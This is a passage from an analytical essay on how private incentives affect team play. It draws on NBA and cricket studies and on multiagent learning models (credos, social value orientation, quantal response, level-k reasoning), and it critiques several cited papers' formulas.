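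They explained the fall by the larger audience for playoff games, which includes future employers, and by the fact that a basket is easier to notice than the pass before it. To see whether scoring pays, Uhlmann and Barnes looked at 131 players who signed new contracts after the 2003-04 or 2004-05 season. After controlling for previous salary, minutes played, turnovers and whether the player was a centre, they found that each extra field goal was associated with about $22,000 more in later salary. Each extra assist was associated with about $6,100 less, although this result was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.08).

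Players who pass seem to lose money because they give up some of their own chances to score, not because teams penalize passing itself. In the full salary table in Uhlmann and Barnes's manuscript, each additional assist is associated with 0.24 fewer field goals by the passer. At $22,000 a field goal, that accounts for about $5,300 of the $6,100 lost per assist. With the number of field goals held fixed, the remaining effect of an assist is indistinguishable from zero.

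The salary figures show a plausible private incentive, but Uhlmann and Barnes never connect it to the drop in passing during the playoffs. The contracts come from two summers at the start of the period, while the assist ratios come from whole teams over nine seasons. If money were the reason, the players with the most to gain from a new contract should have cut their passing most, just as players in contract years were the most reluctant to heave. Uhlmann and Barnes did not test this, and they leave open whether players want the money or the acclaim. They also point out that owners may pay for scorers because fans like to watch them. In that case the incentive comes from the team's own business, even if it does not help the team win.

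Tougher defence could also produce the whole effect. Playoff teams face only other playoff teams, whose defenders have had days to study their passing. Uhlmann and Barnes answer that dividing assists by field goals corrects for defence, because a strong defence reduces both, and they describe turnovers as a further control. But the comparison of 0.59 with 0.54 is a test of paired averages with no controls. Dividing by field goals also corrects only for a defence that reduces assisted and unassisted baskets in the same proportion. A defence that is especially good at stopping passes will lower the ratio.

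In the pass-or-shoot game, this can happen without any selfishness. Suppose the defender improves, so that a covered pass leads to a goal 20% of the time instead of 30%, and everything else stays the same. A carrier who wants only a team goal now passes on 3/8 of attacks instead of 3/7. Passes and shots are equally likely to succeed at equilibrium, so the share of goals that are assisted falls from 43% to 37.5%. This drop of about five points is the same as in the NBA.

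Uhlmann and Barnes found that playoff teams with more assists per field goal won more games, and they treat the drop in cooperation as harmful. Their estimate implies that a fall of 0.05 assists per field goal is associated with about 0.8 fewer playoff wins. But a team whose passing game works well against a particular opponent will have both more assists and more wins, so the correlation does not show that players should have passed more often. In the regular-season data, which had nearly twice as many team-years, the link was not statistically significant.

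### Batters close to a hundred

Cricket separates a player's gains from his team's more cleanly. Two batters are at the crease at a time, and each keeps batting until the other side gets him out or the innings ends. As the economist Lionel Page pointed out in *Queensland study finds strike rates decrease dramatically close to personal milestones*, the hundredth run adds no more to the team's total than any other, but it means a great deal to the batter. Scores of 50 and especially 100 (a *century*) are landmarks that go into the record books and win him applause, status and perhaps a place in the next team.

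Gauriot and Page (2015), in *I Take Care of My Own*, used this jump in the individual reward to identify the reward's effect on batting. The team's position is almost the same whether a batter is on 99 or 101, so it can hardly explain a large difference in how he bats on the two scores.

In one-day international cricket, each side has a limited number of balls to face, so a batter should score quickly even at some risk of getting out. *Study reveals inner workings of cricket teams* (Kidd, 2015) reports that batters slowed down as they approached a landmark, such as a century, and sped up after passing it. In data from more than 3,500 matches between 1971 and 2014, their scoring rate was more than 40% higher after a century than in the period leading up to it, and they got out about twice as often just after a landmark as just before. Caution made the century more likely but used up balls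 that the team needed.

This design isolates the landmark's effect better than a comparison of whole matches could, but it doesn't show why the landmark changes the batter's behaviour. He may be calculating that a safe single is worth more to him than a risky four. He may also be nervous, and Page suggested that stress might make batters take fewer risks. Either would produce the same behaviour, but only in the first case is the batter choosing to put his own interest first. The cost to the team is also less certain than the change in behaviour. Gauriot and Page write only that these strategies "may be suboptimal at the team level".

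They found that captains allow for these ambitions too. In Test cricket, a match lasts up to five days and can end in a draw if time runs out. A captain whose side has enough runs may therefore *declare*, ending its innings early to leave time to get the other side out. Northwestern University's *Team Captains Let Players Reach Personal Milestones, Even at Expense of Team* gives the example of a batter on 90 runs. If the team is already far enough ahead, waiting for him to reach 100 wastes time. Yet in more than 2,000 Tests from 1880 to 2014, captains were far more likely to declare just after a batter had reached a landmark than when he was just short of one.

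A batter whose captain is waiting for him is following the joint plan, as Adebayo was when his teammates fed him the ball. Page thinks the wait may even help the team, if the batter and the teammates who see it play better for the captain later. The mediator's plan in the chicken game similarly gave up part of the team's best total to keep both players in the plan. A private incentive can alter the plan itself, and an opponent who then expects the rest of the team to resist that incentive will be wrong.

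The same landmark has the opposite effect in Test matches. In *Test cricketers score quickly during the 'nervous nineties'*, Roberts, Little and colleagues (2023) analysed every ball that 366 players faced on scores between 70 and 130 in 712 Tests played between 2004 and 2022. They looked for a sudden break at 100. Their model gives these estimates, with the lowest and highest points on each side of 100.

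| Batter's score | Runs per ball | Chance of a boundary (four or six runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 77–78 | 0.59 | 6.4% |
| 99 | 0.71 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.54 | 5.7% |
| 123–125 | 0.63 | 7.0% |

Test batters speed up through the nineties and slow down abruptly once they have their century. Their chance of getting out stays at about 1.3% per ball on both sides of 100. Scoring faster at no greater risk does the team no obvious harm, so in these matches the private incentive may even lead the batter to play as his team would like.

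The format could well explain the reversal. A one-day side needs quick runs, so its batters normally take risks, and one who wants to protect his wicket can slow down a lot. Roberts and colleagues add that one-day fielders tend to spread out as the innings goes on, and that each bowler may bowl only 60 balls, so the best ones cannot bowl throughout. An established batter can therefore take safe singles on his way to 100. In a Test, the fielding captain often brings his fielders closer as the batter nears his century, to cut off the singles and make him wait. That leaves space behind them, so hitting the ball over their heads is then both the quickest way to 100 and a reasonable response to the field.

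The change in speed may therefore be due as much to the fielders as to the batter. Roberts and colleagues had no record of where the fielders stood, so they could not tell whether a batter was taking advantage of the fielders' positions or rushing out of anxiety. The two studies also cover different years and use different statistical methods, and only the later one accounted for similarities between balls from the same innings or by the same player. To establish that the format is responsible, a study would have to apply one method to both formats over the same years.

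Both studies nevertheless found a sharp change at a number that has no special importance for the team's total, so the landmark clearly affects play. But a fielding captain who knows only that a batter badly wants a hundred can't predict whether the batter will block or attack, because that depends on which is the safer way to reach it in this kind of match and against this field.

### Contracts and pay

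Opponents' reactions make it hard to study private incentives through play on the court. In the pass-or-shoot game, a bonus that everybody knew about changed the defender's behaviour but not how often the carrier shot. Ngo and Roberts (2021), in *There is no 'I' in team*, avoided this problem by measuring whether a player sits out when he is hurt, which opponents do not control.

An NBA player's contract guarantees his salary, so he still gets paid if he is injured in the first year. Near the end of the contract, he needs to earn the next one and may prefer to play hurt. Ngo and Roberts studied 1,978 players between 1991 and 2013, with 7,220 contract signings and 8,454 injuries. In the last three months of a contract, the average player was less likely to miss a game through injury, and when he got hurt he came back 22 days sooner. Elite players, who can count on another contract, missed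 more games than usual. Each additional player in the last three months of his contract reduced his team's chance of winning by more than 2.6%.

Their example is Patty Mills, a guard who played most of the last season of his contract with the San Antonio Spurs with a torn shoulder muscle. It was the best season of his career up to then, and the Spurs gave him a new three-year, $12 million contract. He took the kind of risk that Ngo and Roberts describe, but this does not seem to have hurt his team.

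The end date of a contract is a good source of evidence because both sides fix it long before anyone knows who will be injured. The contrast with elite players is also consistent with concern about future pay. But contracts usually end with the season, when every player has fewer games left to miss, so the effect of an expiring contract is easy to confuse with the effect of the season ending. The estimated fall in the chance of missing a game is 0.06 percentage points, more than 100% of the average rate. A probability cannot fall below zero, so the size of that estimate is hard to take literally.

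Teams also help decide whether a player plays. A team has less reason to protect the long-term health of someone who may leave in the summer, and may press him to return early. It has more reason to rest a star it hopes to keep. The team's incentives could therefore produce the same pattern. Teams with many expiring contracts may also lose more games because they are weaker for other reasons. The study is good evidence that contract dates affect who plays, but weaker evidence that the players are departing from the team's plan.

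Players may also resent what their teammates earn. Jeremy Beus, Shaun Parkinson and Jay Bates examined this in *Show Them the Money? Better Do it Fairly* (2026), using NBA seasons from 2009-10 to 2019-20. They treated the five players with the most minutes as each team's core and checked whether those players' pay matched their performance. According to Washington State University's *Study of NBA finds that pay inequity among top performers erodes cooperation*, teams with greater inequity in the core tended to win less, but inequity was linked to winning only through a measure of coordination. Measures of effort (rebounds and loose balls recovered) had no such link with winning.

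That measure of coordination was the team's defensive rating, which is based on the points it concedes. Good defence requires players to cover for each other, but also good defenders and a good coach. A team that concedes fewer points will almost automatically win more games, so the connection with winning is weak evidence of cooperation. Science 2.0's *Does NBA Income Inequality Impact Team Performance* objects that a player who sees a teammate earning more has a reason to try harder, since he would like to earn as much.

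An earlier NBA study, *When Hierarchy Wins*, found that larger differences in pay and playing time improved performance by helping players coordinate. Both findings can be true. Large differences may help when everyone accepts that the best player earns most, and hurt performance when two players of equal value earn very different amounts. But neither study tracks individual players' choices, so their results can't separate the effect of a private incentive from that of a sense of unfairness, or show which member of the core stopped cooperating.

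### What an opponent can observe

The most useful warning sign for an opponent is a personal total close to a landmark, such as a century in cricket or 40% three-point shooting in basketball. Fielders can see the batter's score on the scoreboard and should revise their forecast of how he will bat as soon as he passes the landmark. In a one-day match, the balls just after a century are a particularly good time to try to get him out. In basketball, Ochai Agbaji of the Raptors had made 40% of his three-point shots before the last game of 2024-25, and finished at 39.9% after making two of eight. He had not attempted a heave all season.

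Contract dates and shooting percentages are public too. Before the heave rule, a defender could have expected an efficient shooter in the last year of his contract to be more reluctant to attempt a heave than a poor shooter with three years left. The defender would also have needed to know the clock and the rulebook. Since 2025, that reluctance should have nearly vanished from the first three quarters, but the old incentive remains in the fourth.

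A player's own history in the same situation may be more informative than any of these. Yardbarker (2025) counted nine heaves by Kevin Durant in 17 seasons and six by LeBron James in the 14 years from 2010-11, when James attempted 17,695 field goals. DNVR counted 123 by Curry since 2013-14. These counts don't adjust for how often each player has the ball at the end of a quarter, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. The effect of a miss on shooting percentage does not explain Durant's low count either. He took only one heave in each of the two seasons in which he led the league in shots, when one more miss would have lowered his percentage least. Players' own accounts are less helpful. Temple claimed that he always shot his heaves, but his record shows five in 16 years.

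There are also signs in the play itself. According to ABC7's *Inside NBA's unwritten rule*, players protecting their percentages hold the ball a beat too long, or make a late extra pass while pretending not to have noticed that time is short. A teammate who does not want the ball may make an odd run that closes off the passing lane. These actions appeal to players partly because they look like ordinary mistakes.

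Opponents already act on such expectations. Test captains bring their fielders in. After the heave rule was introduced, Oklahoma City Thunder coach Mark Daigneault warned his players that more opponents would shoot at the end of quarters and told them not to foul. He also thought that shooters were getting away with travelling violations (illegal steps with the ball) on these plays because people still assumed nobody would shoot, and he expected referees to adjust.

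In the first week of the 2025-26 season, Denver's Jamal Murray dribbled towards two defenders at the end of the first quarter. They backed away, and he stepped between them and scored from 56 feet. The defenders may have been avoiding a foul, as Daigneault advised his own team to do, or they may still have expected Murray to hold the ball until after the buzzer.

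## Group alignment: how much a player weighs himself, his team and everyone

Professional players care about both their own statistics and their team's results. To predict a player's choices, an opponent needs to know how much weight that player puts on each. *Group alignment*, in its simplest sense, is a set of such weights, though some authors use the term for a shared identity instead.

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, call the set of weights a *credo*. A player puts weight ψ on his own reward, φ on his team's average reward and ω on the average reward of everyone in the game. The three weights sum to one, and he tries to maximise

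ψ × (own reward) + φ × (team's average) + ω × (everyone's average).

Suppose six players in three teams of two are picking apples. One player picks 10, his teammate picks 2, and the other four pick 18 between them. His team's average is 6 and the overall average is 5. If he gives a weight of 0.2 to himself, 0.6 to his team and 0.2 to everyone, his reward is (0.2 × 10) + (0.6 × 6) + (0.2 × 5) = 6.6. His teammate, with the same credo, gets 0.4 + 3.6 + 1 = 5, so the first player's reward is only about a third higher, although he picked five times as many apples.

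The carrier's bonus in the pass-or-shoot game can also be expressed as a credo. Suppose the team is the carrier and his teammate, and a goal gives its scorer a reward of 1. If the carrier puts a weight of 0.2 on himself and 0.8 on the team, his own goal is worth 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6 to him and his teammate's goal is worth 0.4. He therefore values his own goal 1.5 times as much as his teammate's, which matches the bonus in the earlier example. If he puts more than 5/9 on himself and the rest on the team, this ratio exceeds the earlier limit of 3.5, and he shoots whatever the defender does.

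The weight a player puts on everyone has no effect in a match between two teams, because the rewards in a zero-sum game always average zero. Radke and colleagues designed the credo for teams that share a world but are not in zero-sum competition, and none of their experiments includes an adversary.

### When cooperation pays

To see how a credo changes a player's incentives, Radke and colleagues analysed a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player a larger benefit *b*. The other player is a teammate with probability *v* and a stranger otherwise, and the player has to choose before he knows which. Whatever the other player does, cooperating has these effects:

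- the player's own reward falls by *c*;
- the average reward of the pair, which stands for everyone's reward, rises by (*b* − *c*)/2;
- the team's reward rises by (*b* − *c*)/2 if the other player is a teammate and falls by *c* if he is a stranger, an average change of *v*(*b* − *c*)/2 − (1 − *v*)*c*, or *v*(*b* + *c*)/2 − *c*.

Weighting each effect by the credo gives the condition for cooperation to pay:

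φ[*v*(*b* + *c*)/2 − *c*] + ω(*b* − *c*)/2 ≥ ψ*c*.

The inequality printed in the paper is different:

φ[*v* − 2*c*/(*b* + *c*)] + ω(*b* − *c*)/2 ≥ ψ*c*.

The team term in the printed inequality is too small by a factor of (*b* + *c*)/2. The appendix reaches the correct inequality but then rescales only the team term when simplifying it. This makes no difference for a player who cares only about his team, because both versions then reduce to *v* ≥ 2*c*/(*b* + *c*), which Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) had already derived in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*. The printed version is wrong for a player with mixed weights, and Radke (2023) repeats it unchanged in his doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems*.

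The error can make players look less cooperative than they should be. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1, *v* = 0.5 and no weight on everyone, defection becomes the better choice under the printed inequality once a player puts more than 1/7 of his weight on himself. The correct limit is 1/3. Radke and colleagues say that a weight of 0.2 on oneself is enough to make defection better in this setting, but such a player should still cooperate.

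When teammates are rare and the cost of cooperating is high, the error is in the opposite direction. With *c* = 3 and *v* = 0.06, the printed formula gives a player who puts a weight of 0.4 on his team and 0.6 on everyone a gain of about 0.32 from cooperating, but he would lose about 0.50.

The derivation also treats the team's reward inconsistently, because it halves the result of a meeting between teammates but counts the whole cost when a player meets a stranger. The agents in the experiments (computer programs that learn by trial and error) trained on the average reward of a team of five, which divides both amounts by five. On that reward, an agent that cares only about its team gains from cooperating whenever *v* is greater than *c*/*b*. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, the threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.2.

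This matters for the paper's most striking claim about the prisoner's dilemma. Radke and colleagues tried nine combinations of *c* and *v*, with 25 agents in five teams. By their formula, purely team-minded agents had an incentive to defect in eight of the nine, yet they learned to cooperate in five. Under the reward the agents trained on, they had an incentive to defect in only six, and in a seventh, cooperating and defecting were equally good.

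Part of the result is still surprising, because the agents could see which team their partner belonged to and so did not need one policy for everybody. When a purely team-minded agent knowingly cooperates with a stranger, it only lowers its team's payoff in that meeting. Yet with *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and *v* = 0.2, nearly all the agents cooperated with strangers. Radke and colleagues suspect that meetings with teammates gave such strong positive feedback that the habit of cooperating spread to meetings with strangers. In the 2022 experiments, agents cooperated with strangers when the benefit was five times the cost but not when it was only twice the cost. An observer who knew these agents' credos exactly and worked out their best choice in each meeting would have predicted the wrong action.

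### Why a little self-interest helped

Cleanup is a computer game in which apples grow in an orchard only if a nearby river is clean. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks and nothing for cleaning, so each would do best to pick apples while the others clean. Radke and colleagues put six learning agents into three teams of two and tried 21 different credos, running each eight times. In each run, all six agents had the same credo. The table gives the mean reward per agent for four of these credos.

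| Weight on self | Weight on team | Weight on everyone | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

Agents that cared only about themselves did worst. But agents that shared everything did much worse than agents that kept 20% for themselves, because they divided the work badly. In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned the river and two picked about 700 apples each. When agents kept 20% for themselves, two cleaned and four picked about 600 each. The counts for the 20% case come from a single run and would give a mean reward of 400, well above the reported 305.5, so some of the eight runs probably went less well.

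Under full sharing, every agent would have earned more if two of the four cleaners had switched to picking, including the two that switched. The agents' interests therefore did not conflict, but they failed to discover that switching would help. Radke and colleagues think the difficulty was *credit assignment*, or working out which action led to which reward.

When six agents share rewards fully, an apple is worth 1/6 to each agent whoever picks it, so an agent's reward hardly distinguishes its own success from another's. If an agent instead puts a weight of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on everyone, an apple it picks is worth 0.2 + 0.8/6, or about 0.33, and an apple another agent picks is worth about 0.13. Radke and Tilbury (2023), in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, add that rewards become more frequent and less informative as the group grows. For example, if each of six agents picks an apple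 on one step in ten, an agent that doesn't share rewards gets one on 10% of steps, always for an apple it picked. If all six share, it gets one on 47% of steps, usually for an apple another agent picked.

Agents that put all their weight on their team of two, and none on themselves, were also among the best performers, so selfishness was not necessary. Sharing with one teammate keeps the feedback clear enough to learn from, as does keeping 20% for oneself.

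A little self-interest helped these agents learn a good joint plan, but this doesn't show that it helps a team that already has one. If the four pickers and two cleaners kept doing the same things under full sharing, they would collect just as many apples. By the end of training, the best agents were all "pulling in the same direction", which is how the hockey player Wayne Gretzky described a successful team, although Radke and colleagues present their result as contrary to his view. A hockey coach can also tell a player that the team has too many defenders, but nobody could tell the agents in Cleanup anything similar.

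In the team-minded setting, raising the weight agents put on themselves from 0.2 to 0.4 was enough to do harm. Only one of the three teams then fully divided its work between a cleaner and a picker, and one agent on another team tried to pick apples while relying on a different team's cleaning. This is the free-riding that Holmström described, and it appeared even though the agents still put more weight on their team than on themselves.

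### The same preference in other notation

Psychologists have long described preferences of this kind by *social value orientation*, which is an angle. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave learning agents such an angle. They plotted an agent's own reward along one axis and the average reward of the others along the other. The angle of the resulting point is

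θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward).

An agent that earns 10 while the others average 5 has an actual angle of about 27°. Each agent also has a target angle. At a target of 0° it wants reward only for itself, at 45° it wants equal rewards, and at 90° it wants all the reward to go to the others. Its utility is its own reward minus a penalty proportional to the gap between its target and actual angles.

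This differs from a credo in more than its units. A player with a credo is always pleased when a teammate scores, but a player with a target of 45° wants equality, so he is less pleased if the teammate already has more goals than he does. If the carrier has scored twice and his teammate has not scored, a target of 45° gives him a new reason to pass. With a credo, only the value of the next goal matters, so his choice does not depend on who scored earlier.

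*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) describes another version of social value orientation, similar to an older model of human preferences by Griesinger and Livingston. In this version, the player maximises (cos θ × own reward) + (sin θ × others' average reward), so the angle sets two fixed weights, as a credo does. The angle can also exceed 45°, which describes a carrier who would rather see his teammate score. A credo with no negative weights can't describe him, because a goal he scores adds as much to his team's average as one his teammate scores, and may also count as his own reward.

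In *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Durugkar, Liebman and Stone mixed the reward for a shared task with each agent's own preference about how to do it. They proved that agents can reach an equilibrium with the best possible result on the task even if their preferences are not fully aligned with it. Some mixtures also did better than the task reward alone. But a preference about how to do a task usually threatens a team less than a wish for a larger share of the reward. For example, a midfielder who likes long passes can often play them without hurting his team.

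Yu and Pant (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, add a *loyalty* parameter, which runs from 0 to 1, to Holmström's problem of hidden effort with equally shared output. A more loyal member puts more weight on his teammates' payoffs and less on the cost of his own effort. In the examples, a member with loyalty θ weights his teammates' payoffs by 0.8θ and discounts his own effort cost by a fraction 0.3θ.

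These rules fit the earlier example in which two players split the output *e*₁ + *e*₂ and effort *e* costs *e*²/2. A player with loyalty θ chooses

*e* = (1 + 0.8θ) / (2 − 0.6θ).

Yu and Pant prove that a player's effort rises with his loyalty. With no loyalty he exerts 0.5, as before. At θ = 0.71 he reaches the efficient level of 1. At θ = 0.9 he exerts about 1.18, which is more than is best for the team, because the extra effort burdens him more than it benefits the two of them.

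Their numerical illustration is wrong. They calculate that a selfish member of a six-person team makes an effort of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 10. But the expression they evaluate, 3.5 to the power 3.33, is about 65, and it gives the effort of the whole team, not of each member. That is nearly 11 per member, more than the maximum of 10. With these numbers, selfish members would already make the maximum effort, so there would be no free-riding for loyalty to reduce.

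The carrier from the pass-or-shoot game can be written in any of these ways:

| Notation | The carrier with the bonus |
|---|---|
| Value of his own goal relative to his teammate's | 1.5 |
| Credo | 0.2 on himself, 0.8 on the team |
| Social value orientation, as fixed weights | about 34° |
| Loyalty, with a weight of 0.8θ on the teammate | about 0.83 |

### Teammates with different weights

If only one player has a private incentive, his weights differ from his teammates'. The main credo experiments gave every agent the same weights, so they could not test this case. Radke's thesis includes trials in which some teams are selfish and others are not, but teammates still share the same credo.

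Radke and Tilbury let every agent tune its own credo. In each agent, a second learning program changes the weights in steps of 0.2 after every 96 episodes, based on the reward the agent has been getting. All six agents began by sharing everything. By the end their mean reward was about 320, compared with 264 for agents that kept sharing everything. In the run that Radke and Tilbury describe in detail, three agents cleaned and three picked until one cleaner switched to picking. Teammates ended up with different credos, and on one team the picker kept slightly more for itself than the cleaner did.

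They call these results preliminary, and there were only four runs. The comparison group, which used full sharing, also settled on three pickers instead of the two in the earlier experiment, after a change to a newer version of the learning software. The harm from full sharing therefore seems to depend partly on the software, as one would expect if the problem lies in learning rather than in the agents' incentives.

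If teammates can have different weights, it also matters what the weights represent. Suppose one player picks 10 apples and has weights of 0.2 on himself and 0.8 on the team, while his teammate picks none and has the opposite weights. By the original formula their rewards are 6 and 1, which add up to 7 although they picked 10 apples. This is fine if the rewards describe how much the players care about the outcome, but not if they are shares of the apples. Radke and Tilbury therefore have each agent put a fraction of its reward equal to its weight on the team into a common pot, then draw from the pot in proportion to that weight. The two players then get 8.4 and 1.6. Under this rule, a high weight on the team also gives a player a larger share of the pot, so it no longer measures generosity alone.

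McKee and colleagues had already mixed agents with different angles in 2020. They trained populations of 30 and drew groups of five to play Cleanup and a harvesting game. Mixed populations had a higher median reward than uniform ones in both games. In Cleanup, those with an average angle of 75° earned a total of 1,938.5, compared with 563.8 for populations in which every agent was an altruist at 90°. In the altruist populations, most agents worked and a few collected nearly all the apples.

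Diversity may not be the cause, however. The uniform populations were all at 0°, 45° or 90°, so there was no uniform population at 75° for comparison. At 45°, the totals in Cleanup were 6.3 for mixed populations and 1.1 for uniform ones, both close to zero. In the harvesting game they were 764.1 and 665.9, a difference well within the variation among the mixed populations.

*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper, explains when different weights should help. In its example, two self-driving cars meet at a crossing without signals. If both care mostly about speed, they may crash, and if both care mostly about safety, they may both wait. They do better if one is keen to go and the other is keen to yield. This is the game of chicken again, but here the players' different preferences, rather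 than a mediator, determine who goes first.

Wang and colleagues show that differences in how agents weight their objectives help the team when each agent gives extra weight to the objective through which it contributes most. For example, suppose a playmaker's training adds 3 units to his team's results if he concentrates on assists and 1 if he concentrates on goals, and the reverse is true for a striker. If both weight the two equally, the team gains 2 + 2 = 4. If the playmaker cares only about assists and the striker only about goals, it gains 6. If they swap, it gains 2. A striker who is greedy for goals may therefore help his team, and a defender who expects the greed to make him abandon the joint plan could be wrong.

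*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach. A fixed team preference sets the trade-off the group should achieve, and each agent learns individual preferences according to how they affect that result. Both methods adjust individual weights to improve the team's result, whereas a player chasing a record has weights that nobody has adjusted for the team's benefit.

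### What the weights leave out

According to *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (2025), when agents weight their objectives differently, each needs to know everyone's weights for the group to reach equilibrium. A simulation can give agents these weights as input. In the pass-or-shoot game, the defender likewise needed to know the size of the carrier's bonus, but a real defender would have to infer it from the carrier's behaviour.

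He would also need to know which private reward the weight applies to, because the designer defines that reward separately from the credo. A carrier with a weight of 0.2 on himself will play differently if his private reward is for goals than if it is for assists or shooting percentage.

Fixed weights are also a difficulty, because a player's behaviour can change during a match. A batter on 99 behaves very differently from the same batter on 101, and it would be odd to say that he became more loyal to his team in between. The model can keep his weights constant and add a large private reward for the hundredth run, but the forecast then depends on knowing about the landmark as much as on knowing the weights. If his concern for the team changes, because he has quarrelled with the captain or the match is already lost, no single credo will describe him. Radke and Tilbury's agents change their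 weights over many thousands of steps, whereas a player can change his mind between one attack and the next.

A player's actions may not clearly reveal his weights, even when the weights are constant. McKee and colleagues found that their agents acted less selfishly when given a larger angle, but still somewhat more selfishly than the angle implied. In the prisoner's dilemma, Radke and colleagues' team-minded agents cooperated with strangers more than their credo gave them reason to. An observer who assumed that every action was a best response would have inferred weights that were too selfish for McKee's agents and too generous for Radke's. To recover the true weights, he would also need to know how far each agent's actions depart from a best response.

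## Bounded rationality: telling a mistake from a private aim

*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) recounts Herbert Simon's view that people who can't work out the best option *satisfice*, meaning they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it. Suppose a carrier will settle for a 35% chance of a goal and thinks of the shot first. Against a defender who covers the pass half the time, a shot scores 35% of the time, so he shoots without noticing that a pass would have scored 50% of the time. He looks selfish to his open teammate, even though he wants exactly what the team wants.

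An opponent can't forecast much from satisficing alone, because it doesn't specify where the aspiration level comes from or which option the player thinks of first. Later models are more exact. In quantal response the player misjudges how good his options are, in level-k reasoning he misjudges his opponent, and in limited search he overlooks what happens later.

### Mistakes that depend on their cost

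A player who follows a *quantal response* rule chooses better actions more often, but not always. In the most common version, the *logit* rule, he chooses action *a* with probability

exp(λ*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*u*(*b*)),

where *u* is his expected utility and the sum runs over all his available actions. The *rationality parameter* λ says how sharply his choices follow utility. At zero he chooses at random, and as λ grows he approaches an exact best response. With only two actions, the rule says that the log-odds of shooting (the natural logarithm of the chance that he shoots divided by the chance that he passes) equal λ times the difference in utility between a shot and a pass. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, cite laboratory estimates of λ between 4 and 16 for utilities that run from 0 to 1.

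Suppose a carrier with λ = 5 wants only a team goal and can see which way the defender has gone. If the defender has covered the shot, shooting lowers the team's expected payoff by 0.5, and he still shoots 8% of the time. If the defender has covered the pass, passing lowers it by only 0.2, and he still passes 27% of the time.

When the two sides choose at the same time, each has to allow for the other's errors. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) defined a *quantal response equilibrium* as a set of strategies in which every player responds in this noisy way to the noisy play of the others. They proved that one always exists, and that the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish. The table gives the equilibrium of the pass-or-shoot game when both players have the same λ and the carrier has no private incentive.

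| λ | Carrier passes | Defender covers the pass | Attack scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 58% | 63% | 42.3% |
| 10 | 54% | 69% | 41.6% |
| 100 | 44% | 72% | 41.4% |
| Infinite (Nash) | 43% | 71% | 41.4% |

The carrier's errors make him pass more often than the Nash equilibrium requires because the defender makes errors too. An error-prone defender covers the pass less than 5/7 of the time, which makes passing the better choice, and even a careless carrier leans towards the better choice. Errors therefore need not look like selfishness, and in this game they look like generosity.

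The logit rule has some odd features. It treats every action as a separate option, so if the carrier has one teammate to pass to and the pass is worth as much as a shot, he shoots half the time, but a second, equally good teammate lowers that to a third. The rule also leaves out the code word, so it can't represent a player who obeys a call simply because it is the call. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a player can follow the rule perfectly only if he knows the exact value of every action, which is strange for a model of limited minds.

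### Thinking too few steps ahead

In a quantal response equilibrium, players make errors but have correct beliefs about how often everyone else does. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe this as consistency between the beliefs behind the choices and the choices themselves. *Level-k* models drop that requirement and usually keep exact best responses. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player assumes that his opponent is at level 0 and plays a best response, a level-2 player does the same against level 1, and so on. In the pass-or-shoot game, this gives:

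| Level | Carrier | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Random | Random |
| 1 | Passes | Covers the pass |
| 2 | Shoots | Covers the pass |
| 3 | Shoots | Covers the shot |
| 4 | Passes | Covers the shot |

Level 5 is the same as level 1, so the cycle repeats. An observer who knew the carrier's level could predict him perfectly, but misjudging the level by one can reverse the forecast.

In the related *cognitive hierarchy* model, each player thinks he faces a mixture of all the lower levels. If the number of steps of reasoning follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5, a typical figure for laboratory games, then every carrier above level 1 shoots and every defender above level 0 covers the pass. Over the whole population, carriers pass 45% of the time, close to the Nash figure of 43%, but defenders cover the pass 89% of the time, well above their Nash figure of 71%.

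A private bonus can lead a player to the same choice as an extra step of reasoning. A level-1 carrier expects a pass to score 50% of the time and a shot 35%, so he passes. If he values his own goals at 1.5 times a teammate's, the shot is worth 0.525 to him and the pass 0.5, so he shoots, as a level-2 carrier with no bonus would. Only the level-1 carrier will go back to passing once he has his record.

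Level-k models suit first meetings best, because a player who has faced the same defender for years can predict him from experience. Their predictions also depend heavily on how a level-0 player is assumed to behave. If the level-0 carrier shoots by instinct rather than choosing at random, the level-1 defender covers the shot instead of the pass, and the level-2 carrier passes instead of shooting.

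A player with *limited search depth* works out a limited number of moves ahead and roughly estimates the rest. The pass-or-shoot game has only one move each, so the scoring chances already include anything that happens afterwards. But suppose one in three of the goals that follow a pass needs a further pass to a third player, and the carrier looks no further than his teammate's first attempt. He then counts only two-thirds of a pass's value. Against the defender who covers the pass 5/7 of the time, he values a pass at 0.276 and a shot at 0.414, so he shoots.

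This model does not specify how good the estimate is at the point where the search stops. An experienced carrier may search just as shallowly and still make no mistake, because he knows from hundreds of attacks that giving this teammate the ball leads to a goal 41% of the time, even without tracing how.

### A team that misjudges its own plan

A team can also stray from its best plan even when all its members want the same thing. *Games Played by Teams of Players* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2022) models this with teams whose members all receive the same payoff. Each member sees only an estimate of each action's value, equal to the true value plus a random error that averages zero. A collective choice rule, such as majority voting, turns the members' estimates into one action. In a *team equilibrium*, the estimates are right on average given how the other teams actually play. A team with one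 member is a quantal response player.

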